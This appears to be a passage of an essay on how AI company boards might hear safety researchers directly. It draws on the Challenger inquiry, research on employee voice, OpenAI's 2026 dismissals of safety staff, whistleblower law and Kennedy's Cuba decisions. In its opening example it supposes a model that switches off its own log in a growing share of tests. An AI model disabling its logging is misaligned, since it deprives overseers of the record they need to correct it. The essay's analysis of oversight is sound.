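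An outsider can sometimes notice what insiders have stopped noticing. In a briefing on the seals, Feynman saw that one recommendation called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" while another, on the same page, said it was safe to keep flying. He also found that engineers had loosened the standard for cracks in the engines' turbine blades, so that NASA counted only a complete break as a failure, while American aviation regulators counted any crack. But he knew that a shuttle had just exploded, and he might have been less suspicious a year before.

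The same thing could happen in an AI laboratory. Suppose one model switches off its log in 1% of tests, and the company releases it without any harm. The next model does so in 2% of tests and the one after in 4%, and both also seem fine. If a director asks the testing team whether anything worries them, the team may sincerely say no. She would learn more by asking what rate would have stopped a release two years ago.

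### How much a second route adds

A warning can disappear without anybody behaving very badly. In the invented example, the finding about the log must be handed over four times, from the researcher to her team lead, then to the internal safety group, the chief executive and the board committee. Suppose a serious warning survives each handover intact 80% of the time. The chance that it reaches the committee intact is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

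If the researcher and the committee also have a direct channel that works half the time, whether or not the managers pass the warning on, it catches half of the 59% of warnings that the reporting line loses. This raises the share of warnings that arrive by about 29 percentage points, to 70%.

Better managers could achieve almost as much. If each handover worked 90% of the time, the reporting line alone would deliver 66% of warnings. Removing one of the four handovers would help less, raising the figure from 41% to 51%. Someone who favors access through management could fairly argue for improving the reporting line first, although a board may find it easier to arrange a few meetings than to change everyone's habits.

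The gain from a second route also depends on the two routes failing for different reasons. Suppose that in 40% of cases the researcher is too afraid to tell anyone, so both routes fail. To keep the overall success rates at 41% and 50%, the reporting line must work in 68% of the remaining cases and the direct channel in 83%. At least one of them then works in about 95% of that remaining 60%, so 57% of all warnings arrive.

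| How often fear silences the researcher on both routes | Reporting line alone | With the direct channel |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 70% |
| 40% of the time | 41% | 57% |
| 50% of the time | 41% | 50% |

In the last row, fear is the only reason the direct channel fails. The reporting line then misses everything the direct channel misses, and the gain falls to 9 points. A company with this problem would do better to make researchers less afraid than to add a third or fourth channel that depends on the same frightened people.

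Normalization lowers every figure in the table. If researchers still recognize a real danger only half the time, the 41% falls to about 20% and the 70% to 35%. More conversations with the same staff would not reveal the dangers they no longer recognize. An outside expert might find some of them by comparing the current test standards with older ones, because that comparison does not depend on anyone at the company being worried.

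The calculation covers only warnings that should reach the committee. Managers also stop mistaken warnings, as the team lead did by having the faulty test fixed, and a direct channel would let some of those through. The calculation also cannot measure how often executives deliberately withhold information, as OpenAI's directors accused Altman of doing in 2023.

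## Will researchers speak openly to an overseer?

A director learns little from speaking directly with a researcher who holds back. Before saying anything unwelcome, the researcher will probably want to believe that it won't harm her and that the director might act on it. Senior people can unintentionally weaken both beliefs.

### Fear of leaders several levels up

Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, interviewed 89 employees at a large technology company. The employees came from two manufacturing units and two research and development units. In each pair, one unit had scored high and the other low on a company survey about speaking up.

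Detert and Treviño found that leaders two to five levels above employees directly affect whether they feel safe speaking up. When interviewees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned these leaders nearly as often as their own bosses. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that immediate bosses determined whether speaking up felt safe, while top management influenced the general mood from a distance.

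Their reasons, however, depended on the leader's rank. People mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear when they talked about their immediate boss, usually because they thought the boss lacked the power to fix anything. Fear was the more common reason with more senior leaders. Those who cited futility thought a senior leader could act but wouldn't be interested enough to.

Much of the fear had little to do with how a particular leader behaved. Employees seemed to defer to authority almost automatically, so they could be more guarded with a senior leader than with an equally approachable supervisor. A director who visits the testing team will probably find people guarded too, however friendly she is.

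Detert and Treviño also suggest that formal arrangements such as hotlines, open-door policies and scripted skip-level meetings can make employees feel less safe, because setting up a special way to speak implies that speaking is dangerous. One interviewee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" The worry is plausible, but the interviews cannot show that the arrangements caused the fear, since a company whose staff are already afraid may be more likely to open a hotline.

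The leaders in the study were managers with power over people's careers. A board director doesn't set researchers' pay, so they might find her less frightening, but she is also a stranger who can help dismiss the chief executive. The study found that the most influential leaders were those who could settle a unit's main uncertainties, such as plant directors in manufacturing. For a safety team, that may be the executive who decides on releases. If so, his attitude to these meetings could affect what researchers say more than the board director's manner does.

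### What speaking up costs and achieves

Employees often stay silent about concerns at work. In a 2003 study by Frances Milliken and two colleagues, 85% of the 40 employees interviewed recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Leaders may not notice this silence. The management scholar Sean Martin, quoted in Butcher's *Insecure leaders discourage employees from speaking their minds*, says that people in power can be poor judges of how safe others feel about speaking up.

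Employees have some reason to be careful. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two studies in which leaders were less likely to give power to people who raised concerns about workplace decisions, even though such people help find problems and solutions. A researcher who wants to lead a team could lose the chance without anyone firing or even criticizing her.

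Employees who take a suggestion to a higher-ranking superior instead of a lower-ranking one may seem more competent but less warm, according to two experiments reported in the thesis *Choose Wisely*. Superiors of all ranks thought it more appropriate to approach the lower-ranking one. If directors share this view, they may think slightly less of a researcher who comes to them, even though she is trying to help them.

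The benefit of speaking up depends on who is listening. For *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (2013), Detert, Burris and colleagues surveyed 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when more people spoke up to the unit's leader, who could act on what they said, and worse when more people spoke up to coworkers who could change little. The performance data came later than the survey, which strengthens the evidence, but other differences between the units could still explain the pattern.

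OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so a researcher has good reason to think speaking to it might achieve something. She has less reason to confide in a director who can't. But even a powerful committee may look uninterested if researchers never hear what it did with their information.

None of this research tested conversations between directors and safety researchers. *Leadership in Layers* (Schilpzand, Nerona and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider literature on skip-level leaders, found that most of it cannot establish cause and effect. Many companies hold skip-level meetings, but research on them is scarce, according to *Being Bypassed*, a study of the managers whom the meetings skip. The findings are a good reason to expect some reticence from safety researchers, but they are not enough to predict how much.

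AI researchers may also be bolder than most employees. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best of them are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that many openly criticize their employers' plans on social media. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed the petition "Pacing the Frontier".

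People like these may not need much protection, but a less famous tester with most of her savings in unvested stock may need more. Signing a petition with 1,000 others is also safer than telling a director about a confidential test result that only four people know.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident that summer, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

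The timing made the dismissals look worse. On September 12, Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access. At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days later. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, treat the sequence as evidence against OpenAI, but it is weak evidence because a leak investigation could have ended that week by coincidence.

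OpenAI said on October 1 that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

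The three published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on October 8. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also denied having abandoned its commitment to safety.

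The researchers say they acted within their jobs, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues explain in the letter that the executive had given her access to the account for recruiting. She asked IT staff to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but they did not. Messages to both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

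Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, understood that senior people supported it, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them outside the company. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

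In the letter, all three also respond to rumors. They deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They also mention an allegation about a "shared board-level memo" and write that OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not respond to what they believe is a mistaken assumption. They do not say what the memo contained or who supposedly received it.

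### What remains in dispute

Both accounts could be true if Korbak told METR something he shouldn't have. He could have lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and OpenAI could also be right that he mishandled sensitive information. The main factual dispute is whether he did, and whether a rule in force at the time forbade it.

OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went along. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a clear general rule on confidential information but no settled rule on what employees may tell an outside investigator. The policies and Korbak's messages to METR would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has published neither. It may have good reasons, such as protecting former employees' privacy or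 avoiding a lawsuit.

The researchers' account has gaps too. They have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well. They write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs", but they could be wrong. OpenAI has not publicly answered their most specific claims, such as Wang's claim that she asked for her access to the email account to be removed. The company's IT records should show whether she did.

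The Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. OpenAI's management responded instead, with its public statement and a memo to staff. The committee may have looked into the matter privately. It has a right of access to employees, so it could have asked the researchers' former managers what they had approved. Even a short statement that it had done so would have let the remaining staff know that somebody other than the executives had checked.

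Another OpenAI researcher made a similar complaint two years earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company fired in 2024, said he had sent board members a memo criticizing its security. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. The blog post *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* concluded that, if he was telling the truth, this looked like retaliation. The official reason was mainly that he had shared a different document with outside researchers. A spokesperson later said his concerns had not led to his departure.

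Aschenbrenner's case is more direct evidence about contact with directors, because he says the company punished him for it. In 2026 Balesni's talks with board members were part of his defense, and nobody has reported that OpenAI gave them as a reason for dismissing him. The later dismissals are better evidence about the risks of speaking with outside experts.

### How unclear rules deter contact

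Even if OpenAI is right that all three broke clear policies, their former colleagues have not seen a public explanation of what each of them did. If the company had said, for example, that one of them sent METR a particular kind of file without approval, others could avoid doing that and carry on with the rest of their work. Without an explanation, a cautious colleague may avoid METR altogether.

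If the researchers are right, the lesson is more discouraging. Balesni says he checked in with his managers throughout, and Korbak had an assigned role in dealing with METR, so colleagues who believe them will conclude that a manager's approval is not enough.

The effect on one person can be large even if dismissal remains unlikely. Suppose a researcher would lose $3 million in stock if the company dismissed her. If she thinks a frank conversation with a director carries a 0.2% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $6,000. If she can no longer tell what the rules allow and puts the risk at 5%, her expected loss is $150,000. She would bear that loss herself, while most of the benefit of a warning would go to other people.

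Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and work as they used to, and that everyone is "left guessing where the line is". They were in a position to hear this from friends, but nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the dismissals. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced four assessors, including METR.

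Punishing leaks can also make executives more willing to let outsiders speak with staff, since they will not allow it if employees can give away secrets without consequences. A company that wants to keep its secrets and still have employees speak openly therefore has to say precisely what they may not share. It should preferably do this before dismissing anyone for a leak.

### Legal protection in California and federally

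California's SB 53 protects some of these conversations. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague who assesses or manages safety risks and can investigate or correct the problem. The act also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel.

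The act also helps employees prove their case. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. A court can issue an injunction against the developer and award the employee her lawyers' fees.

An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, covers employees at ordinary companies too. It protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law, even if the breach poses no catastrophic danger. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal. For example, no general law forbids a company from releasing a model that switched off its log in 12 of 1,000 tests.

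The table shows whether these laws would protect the researcher in that example, assuming her concern was about something serious or illegal enough to qualify.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes |
| A director of the company that employs her | Probably | Probably |
| A Foundation director who only observes the company's board | Unclear | Unclear |
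| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| An outside assessor such as METR | No | No |

The lack of protection for employees who talk to outside assessors matters most after the events at OpenAI. Even if everything Korbak says is true, neither law seems to protect an employee who talks to METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of the company. SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors, or employees whose jobs don't involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

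SB 53's high threshold is a problem here, as it is for the internal channel. The law protects a researcher better once she is nearly certain that a danger is catastrophic, and by then the model may be in use.

Federal law offers fewer protections specific to AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, including to people inside the company with authority to investigate. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the Act could protect a researcher there who reports that the company misled investors about a model's safety. The Dodd-Frank Act also protects people who report securities violations, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that they must have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a researcher who told only a director would not be covered.

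Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell the government or their company about serious AI dangers, even when no law has been broken. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, though it long ago gave whistleblower protections to nuclear and airline workers.

Such a law would help, but lawsuits are slow, and even if a researcher wins, her old team may no longer want her. Disputes about confidential information are especially hard to win. OpenAI's stated reason for the October dismissals is the kind of independent reason an employer would offer in court, whether or not it was the real one.

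### Three ways to lower the cost

Anonymity protects a researcher best when many people know what she reports. Only four people know about the 25 cases, so it would protect her poorly there. The director also has trouble asking an anonymous source follow-up questions or judging how much the source knows. An anonymous channel is worth having for a frightened employee with serious evidence, but it is poorly suited to routine questions.

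If the director interviews all ten members of the testing team, privately and one at a time, the interviews don't reveal whether anyone wanted to talk. If she had to see the team together, she could have everyone write down an estimate before anyone announced one, as Feynman did with the shuttle engineers.

The choice of questions also affects how openly researchers speak. Asking "Do you have any concerns?" invites a researcher to criticize her colleagues. If the director asks her how many tests the model tampered with and what she would run next, she only has to describe her work. That should feel less like dissent, though her answer can still get her into trouble if it contradicts the official paper.

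Interviewing a team of ten for half an hour each would take five hours, which may be more than a part-time director has in a month. She could interview one team each quarter, or the committee could hire someone to do it. Detert and Treviño also identified the risk that a scripted meeting may make people more wary. Holding the interviews every year, including years when nothing has gone wrong, might reduce this risk.

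Written permission is the most direct way to address the uncertainty that followed the dismissals. The chief executive could sign a one-page statement that safety staff may discuss test results, methods and unresolved disagreements with any member of the committee, without telling their managers. It should list the few subjects that are off limits, such as model weights and unpatched security holes, and name someone who can answer questions about the rest within a day. With a similar page for METR, Korbak could have known what he was allowed to share, and it would have been easier to decide afterwards whether he had broken the rules.

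Written permission to answer a director's questions does little for someone who is nervous around powerful people, and a new chief executive could withdraw it. It also cannot stop a manager from quietly giving a researcher worse projects. But it is the easiest of the three methods to adopt, and the other two will work better with it, because people who have it are less likely to spend the interview wondering whether they should answer.

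The committee could go further and review the dismissal of any safety researcher who had spoken with it in the past year. This would make retaliation harder to disguise, since executives would have to show the directors their evidence while it was still recent. But it would give an underperforming employee a reason to ask to meet the committee, and could draw directors into ordinary personnel disputes. A reasonable limit would be to let the committee examine the stated reason and ask for more evidence, but leave the final decision to the chief executive.

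## Did Kennedy's wider circle of advisers improve his decisions?

Frank conversations are worth a director's time only if they improve decisions. Two of John F. Kennedy's decisions are often cited as evidence that they can. In April 1961 he relied on a small group of planners and approved an invasion of Cuba that failed within three days. In October 1962 he consulted many more people about the Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet Union removed them without a war.

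### Who planned and judged the Bay of Pigs invasion

In 1960, under Dwight Eisenhower, the CIA began planning to help Cuban exiles overthrow Fidel Castro. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, was the main force behind the invasion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume X*, an official guide to the documents. Bissell was also one of the plan's main judges. He assured Kennedy in writing that it was sound and warned that Castro would soon be too strong to remove. American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* reports that after each meeting he took the only copies of the maps and papers back to the CIA, so nobody at the White House could study them at leisure.

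The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, came closest to giving Kennedy a second opinion. In February they wrote that a landing near the town of Trinidad had a "fair chance of ultimate success" if enough Cubans joined in within two days. General David Gray, who led their evaluation, later said he had meant odds of about 30%, but the paper gave no number. The Chiefs also admitted they knew the exile force only at second or third hand. Three officers then visited its camp in Guatemala. They approved of the men's training but found the supply arrangements inadequate.

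Kennedy wanted to hide the American role, so in March the CIA moved the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, a swampy area about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs called the new plan feasible but preferred the old one. On March 29 Kennedy asked Bissell, who wanted the plan approved, whether the invaders could slip away and fight as guerrillas if the landing failed. Bissell answered that they would have to be withdrawn. A later inquiry found that Kennedy and his senior officials had approved the invasion partly because they thought the men could become guerrillas. Either Kennedy did not take in Bissell's answer or somebody gave him a different one afterwards.

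### The people Kennedy did not hear from

The plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion depended on how ordinary Cubans would react, and the government employed people who studied that. According to *A Thousand Days* (1965), by the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger, the CIA never officially told Robert Amory, the head of its analysts, about the invasion. Nobody asked the officers on the State Department's Cuban desk whether it could work. Roger Hilsman, who ran the department's intelligence bureau, learned of the plan and asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to let his Cuba specialists study it. Rusk refused because the secret was too closely held. Rusk's deputy, Chester Bowles, gave him a memorandum opposing the invasion, but Rusk did not pass it on to Kennedy.

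Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, knew of the Bay of Pigs plan only from press reports and rumors. He had sat on the president's board of intelligence consultants until the end of 1960, and he and a colleague had investigated a similar failure in Indonesia. In his *Robert A. Lovett Oral History Interview* (1964), he said he had thought it "complete nonsense" that Cubans would welcome a small landing party. He said this three years after the invasion failed, and hindsight made it easier to be sure.

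Some objections did reach Kennedy. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at a meeting on April 4, but the other advisers present supported it. Schlesinger put his doubts in memorandums but said little in the meetings, which he later regretted. On the eve of the landing, Kennedy took Rusk's advice and called off a second air strike on Castro's planes. Bissell and the CIA's deputy director protested, and Rusk offered to let them speak to the president directly, but they decided there was no point.

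About 1,500 exiles landed on April 17. Castro's remaining aircraft sank two of their supply ships that morning, and by April 19 the men on the beach had run out of ammunition.

Kennedy often went around his managers, telephoning desk officers at the State Department as well as professors and reporters. He had abolished much of Eisenhower's formal committee system, which his advisers considered "rigid and paper-ridden," according to a history by Smith (1988), who was executive secretary of the National Security Council. He had all the access that supporters of direct access ask for, but he apparently did not ask the Cuban desk about Cuba. A director with an unlimited right to call researchers could make the same mistake if a persuasive executive had already told her what she wanted to know.

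### What Kennedy changed

Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to lead the inquiry. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, was a member, and Lovett found it awkward to criticize the agency in front of him. Taylor's group reported that officials had met without considering written operational plans or recording what they decided. It also faulted the Chiefs for seeming to approve a plan they had reservations about.

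Dulles and Bissell left the CIA within a year. Kennedy brought Taylor into the White House and later made him chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The White House opened the Situation Room, where the president's staff could read incoming cables without waiting for departments to forward them. Schlesinger sent Kennedy ideas for reorganizing the CIA, including a memorandum, published by the National Security Archive (2026), on how the British kept their secret service under "continuous policy control."

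Kennedy's own habits were harder to change. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote to Kennedy in May 1961 that he had caught the president on only three mornings, for about eight minutes in all. Bundy added that Kennedy never saw about half the papers he personally asked for, because he had lost interest by the time he was free.

### The ExComm's first week

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962. Two days later Kennedy assembled the advisers who became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. The group had about a dozen members and often consulted experts inside and outside the government, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Kennedy secretly taped many of its meetings.

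On October 18 Arthur Lundahl, who led the CIA's photo interpreters, briefed Kennedy in person on newly discovered sites for longer-range missiles. Kennedy asked how many sites and launch pads there were, how much of the island the photographs covered, and whether an untrained observer could see missiles in them. Lundahl thought that would be difficult, according to the transcript in Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001).

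Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, preferred a naval blockade. He thought the Soviets cared about legal justifications and would probably not challenge a lawful blockade. But he did not believe Khrushchev would "just back down," and he warned that the blockade might end in an air strike anyway.

Kennedy also heard from three prominent outsiders, who disagreed with one another. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted an immediate strike on the missile sites. John McCone, the CIA director, consulted Eisenhower at Kennedy's request, and Eisenhower seemed to favor an all-out attack aimed at Havana. Lovett later recalled urging a blockade, but Kennedy, dictating notes within hours of their conversation, recorded that Lovett was not convinced any action was desirable. An overseer who relies on private conversations should probably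 write them down and let the other person check the notes.

Kennedy missed several meetings, partly because he kept up his campaign trips to avoid alarming the press. On October 19 his advisers split into two groups to draft plans, one for a blockade and the other for an air strike. The groups then criticized each other's plans, spending about two hours on the blockade and little more than half an hour on the strike. McCone declined to join the strike group because of his intelligence duties, a separation Bissell had not kept in 1961.

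The session was less independent of the president than it looked. According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Bundy said he had argued for a strike when he spoke with Kennedy that morning. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, then said with a grin that he had spoken with him even more recently and argued against one. The day was still useful, because the advisers came to see that starting with a blockade, the milder action, would not rule out a strike if the blockade failed.

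Leonard Meeker, a relatively junior State Department lawyer, also influenced how Kennedy presented the blockade. Meeker suggested calling it a "defensive quarantine," and Kennedy used the word "quarantine" in his speech announcing it.

### General Sweeney and the list of targets

On the morning of October 21, Kennedy questioned General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike, in front of Taylor and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. Sweeney said the strike would succeed but was unlikely to destroy every known missile. Taylor said it would destroy 90% of them at best.

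That figure covered only the missiles the Americans had found. According to McNamara's notes, published by Teaching American History as *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), the Americans assumed there were about 48 missiles in Cuba and had located about 30. Destroying 90% of those 30 would have left about 21 missiles. The CIA believed between 8 and 12 missiles were already operational.

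The day before he spoke with Sweeney, Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). On the same day as that meeting, McNamara told him that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. Sweeney favored a strike but confirmed its main weakness, which probably made Kennedy more comfortable with a choice he had already made.

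The conversation changed the plan for a strike. On October 20 Taylor had urged Kennedy to include Soviet-built fighters and bombers among the targets, but Kennedy had refused and ordered plans against the missiles alone. After Sweeney recommended the same thing, Kennedy agreed. McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962) and Taylor's report to the Chiefs confirm the change. Perhaps Sweeney, the officer responsible for the attack, was more convincing than Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, although overnight reports of more launchers may also have influenced Kennedy. Since Kennedy never ordered the strike, nobody can say whether the longer target list would have been better.

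### Thompson and the two letters

The other exchange took place on October 27. The day before, Khrushchev had privately suggested that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Then he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought most people would consider that a fair trade, and he doubted that Khrushchev would now settle for less.

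Thompson told Kennedy he disagreed. He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. Kennedy then agreed to send a reply based on Khrushchev's first letter. Participants and historians have disagreed about who first proposed this approach. Robert Kennedy claimed the credit, while others have named Thompson, according to History News Network.

Kennedy took Thompson's advice about Khrushchev's pride and changed the public reply, but he kept the trade in case the advice was wrong. That evening Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided the Soviets kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing his missiles.

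### Janis's reading

The psychologist Irving Janis made the contrast between the two decisions famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). By his definition, groupthink occurs when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. He thought it explained why intelligent advisers had accepted the Bay of Pigs plan with so little argument. Many of the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis much better, so he looked for the difference in how they worked.

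Janis advised leaders to keep their preferences to themselves at first, invite criticism and split the group into teams that work separately on the same problem. He said members should discuss the problem with trusted colleagues in their own departments, and somebody should argue against the majority at each meeting. After reaching a decision, the group should meet again to air remaining doubts. He also advised bringing in outside experts, one or more at a time, and encouraging them to challenge the core members' views.

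The ExComm did several of these things, and its rival working groups are an especially close match. Outside experts also challenged its members, but one of them, Acheson, argued for bombing Cuba. Janis could reply that he recommended such experts because they make a group defend its reasoning, which they can do even when they are wrong. That is a fair defense, but a leader still has to judge the advice. If a safety committee invited two respected experts, one might say that a model is ready for release and the other that the company should stop training it.

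The consultations also failed to uncover important facts. On October 20 McNamara told Kennedy that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. There were actually more than 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. None of the advisers, including those who recommended invading, knew this.

### What the tapes show

Janis wrote before historians could hear the recordings. He and others relied heavily on participants' accounts, especially Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969). Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's historian for 23 years, was the first scholar to evaluate the tapes, according to Schwarz's *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013). In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern recalls that he had assumed the usual accounts were accurate until he listened to the tapes.

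Stern argues that Kennedy often led the group and resisted both his civilian advisers and the Chiefs. The transcripts support this well. On October 18, nine days before Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey, Kennedy was already suggesting that they were the only sensible thing to offer. On October 27 he kept returning to the trade while most of his advisers argued against it. If he had followed the majority, he might have made a worse decision.

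Kennedy also kept part of the decision from most of the group. By Bundy's later account, eight advisers helped settle the private message about Turkey. The others, including McCone, Taylor and Vice President Lyndon Johnson, did not know about it, and those who knew let them believe that Khrushchev had backed down without a concession on Turkey.

Kennedy kept the Joint Chiefs at a distance too. Taylor sat on the ExComm, but the full group met Kennedy only once, on October 19, in the week before his speech. Stern writes in another article for History News Network that Kennedy met them "to reveal, not to consult about" the blockade. That may be slightly too strong, because his advisers were still drafting a strike plan that afternoon, which he read the next day. But on the night of October 18, Kennedy had dictated that the consensus was for a blockade, so the rival working groups began after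 he had largely made up his mind.

Stern also rejects Robert Kennedy's portrayal of himself as a dove. According to reviewers of Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, the book finds that Kennedy was "a consistent hardliner" who preferred air strikes to a blockade. The written records are more mixed. He attacked the blockade on October 18 as "a very slow death," but on October 19 and 21 he opposed a surprise strike, comparing it to Pearl Harbor.

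The discussions still gave Kennedy useful information. At the first meeting, on October 16, he said the United States would certainly take out the missiles, according to the transcript in the CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962). Two days later he was planning a blockade. In between, he had heard about the likely Soviet casualties, the doubts about hitting every missile and the probable reaction of allies. He might have reconsidered without his advisers, but they supplied much of the information that gave him reason to.

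### How far two decisions can show cause

Kennedy consulted more widely in 1962 and did better, but much else had changed. He had been president for 21 months instead of three. He gave the crisis far more attention than he had given the invasion, because a mistake could have led to nuclear war. In 1961 he had inherited a plan with a determined sponsor and an exile army that would have been embarrassing to disband. Bissell and Dulles were gone by 1962. The outcome also depended on Khrushchev, who may have decided to withdraw the missiles before he learned of the private promise about Turkey.

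Experience alone may explain much of the improvement. About a week after the Bay of Pigs, before Kennedy had widened his circle of advisers, the Joint Chiefs' chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, recommended flying troops into Laos. Kennedy, who had become more suspicious of military plans, asked how many men could land each day, how many enemy soldiers were nearby, and what would happen if they bombed the airports on the third day.

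The two cases are also connected, because the first decision helped to create the crisis that Kennedy later handled so well. Schwarz reports Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the missile crisis. The failed invasion was part of the reason, since it gave Castro and Khrushchev cause to expect another.

Kennedy's decision about whether to support the overthrow of Ngo Dinh Diem, the president of South Vietnam, weakens the pattern further. Kennedy sent more than a dozen fact-finding missions to the country during his presidency. After travelling there together in September 1963, a marine general told him the war was going well, while a diplomat said it could not be won under Diem. American Heritage argues that Kennedy still could not sort through bad information, and the coup that his government encouraged brought years of instability.

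The Bay of Pigs is better evidence for asking specialists than the missile crisis is. The Chiefs had told Kennedy that the invasion depended on Cuban support, and analysts who followed Cuban opinion worked a few miles from his office. Asking them would have taken an hour or two. He might still have gone ahead for political reasons, but he would have known that his own experts doubted Cubans would support the invasion.

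## Did Bush's consultations on the Iraq surge weaken his commanders?

Consulting more widely can harm an organization even when the advice is good, because the people who run it may lose authority or stop trusting the person at the top. George W. Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq is a useful test of this. In 2006 he and his staff took advice from a retired general and from officers outside the usual chain of command, and several of the generals they bypassed have since given their views on it.

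General George Casey took command of the coalition forces in Iraq in 2004, under General John Abizaid, who was responsible for American operations across the Middle East. Casey planned to train Iraqi forces and hand the fighting over to them. He thought extra American troops would bring temporary relief at best. In February 2006 bombers attacked one of the holiest Shia mosques, in Samarra, and by April Iraq was close to civil war. Bush still told reporters in July that he relied on Casey's judgment.

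### The consultations of June to December 2006

National Security Council staff brought four outside experts to a meeting at Camp David, the presidential retreat, in mid-June. The Washington Examiner's *How Bush Decided on the Surge* describes what each said. Frederick Kagan, a military historian at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wanted more troops to protect the people of Baghdad. Michael Vickers, a former CIA officer, argued that the United States could win with fewer. The writer Robert Kaplan talked about past campaigns against insurgents without taking a side. Eliot Cohen urged Bush to hold his generals accountable, an argument he had also made in his book *Supreme Command*.

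The panel had no visible effect. Casey tried twice that summer to secure Baghdad with the help of Iraqi troops, many of whom did not turn up.

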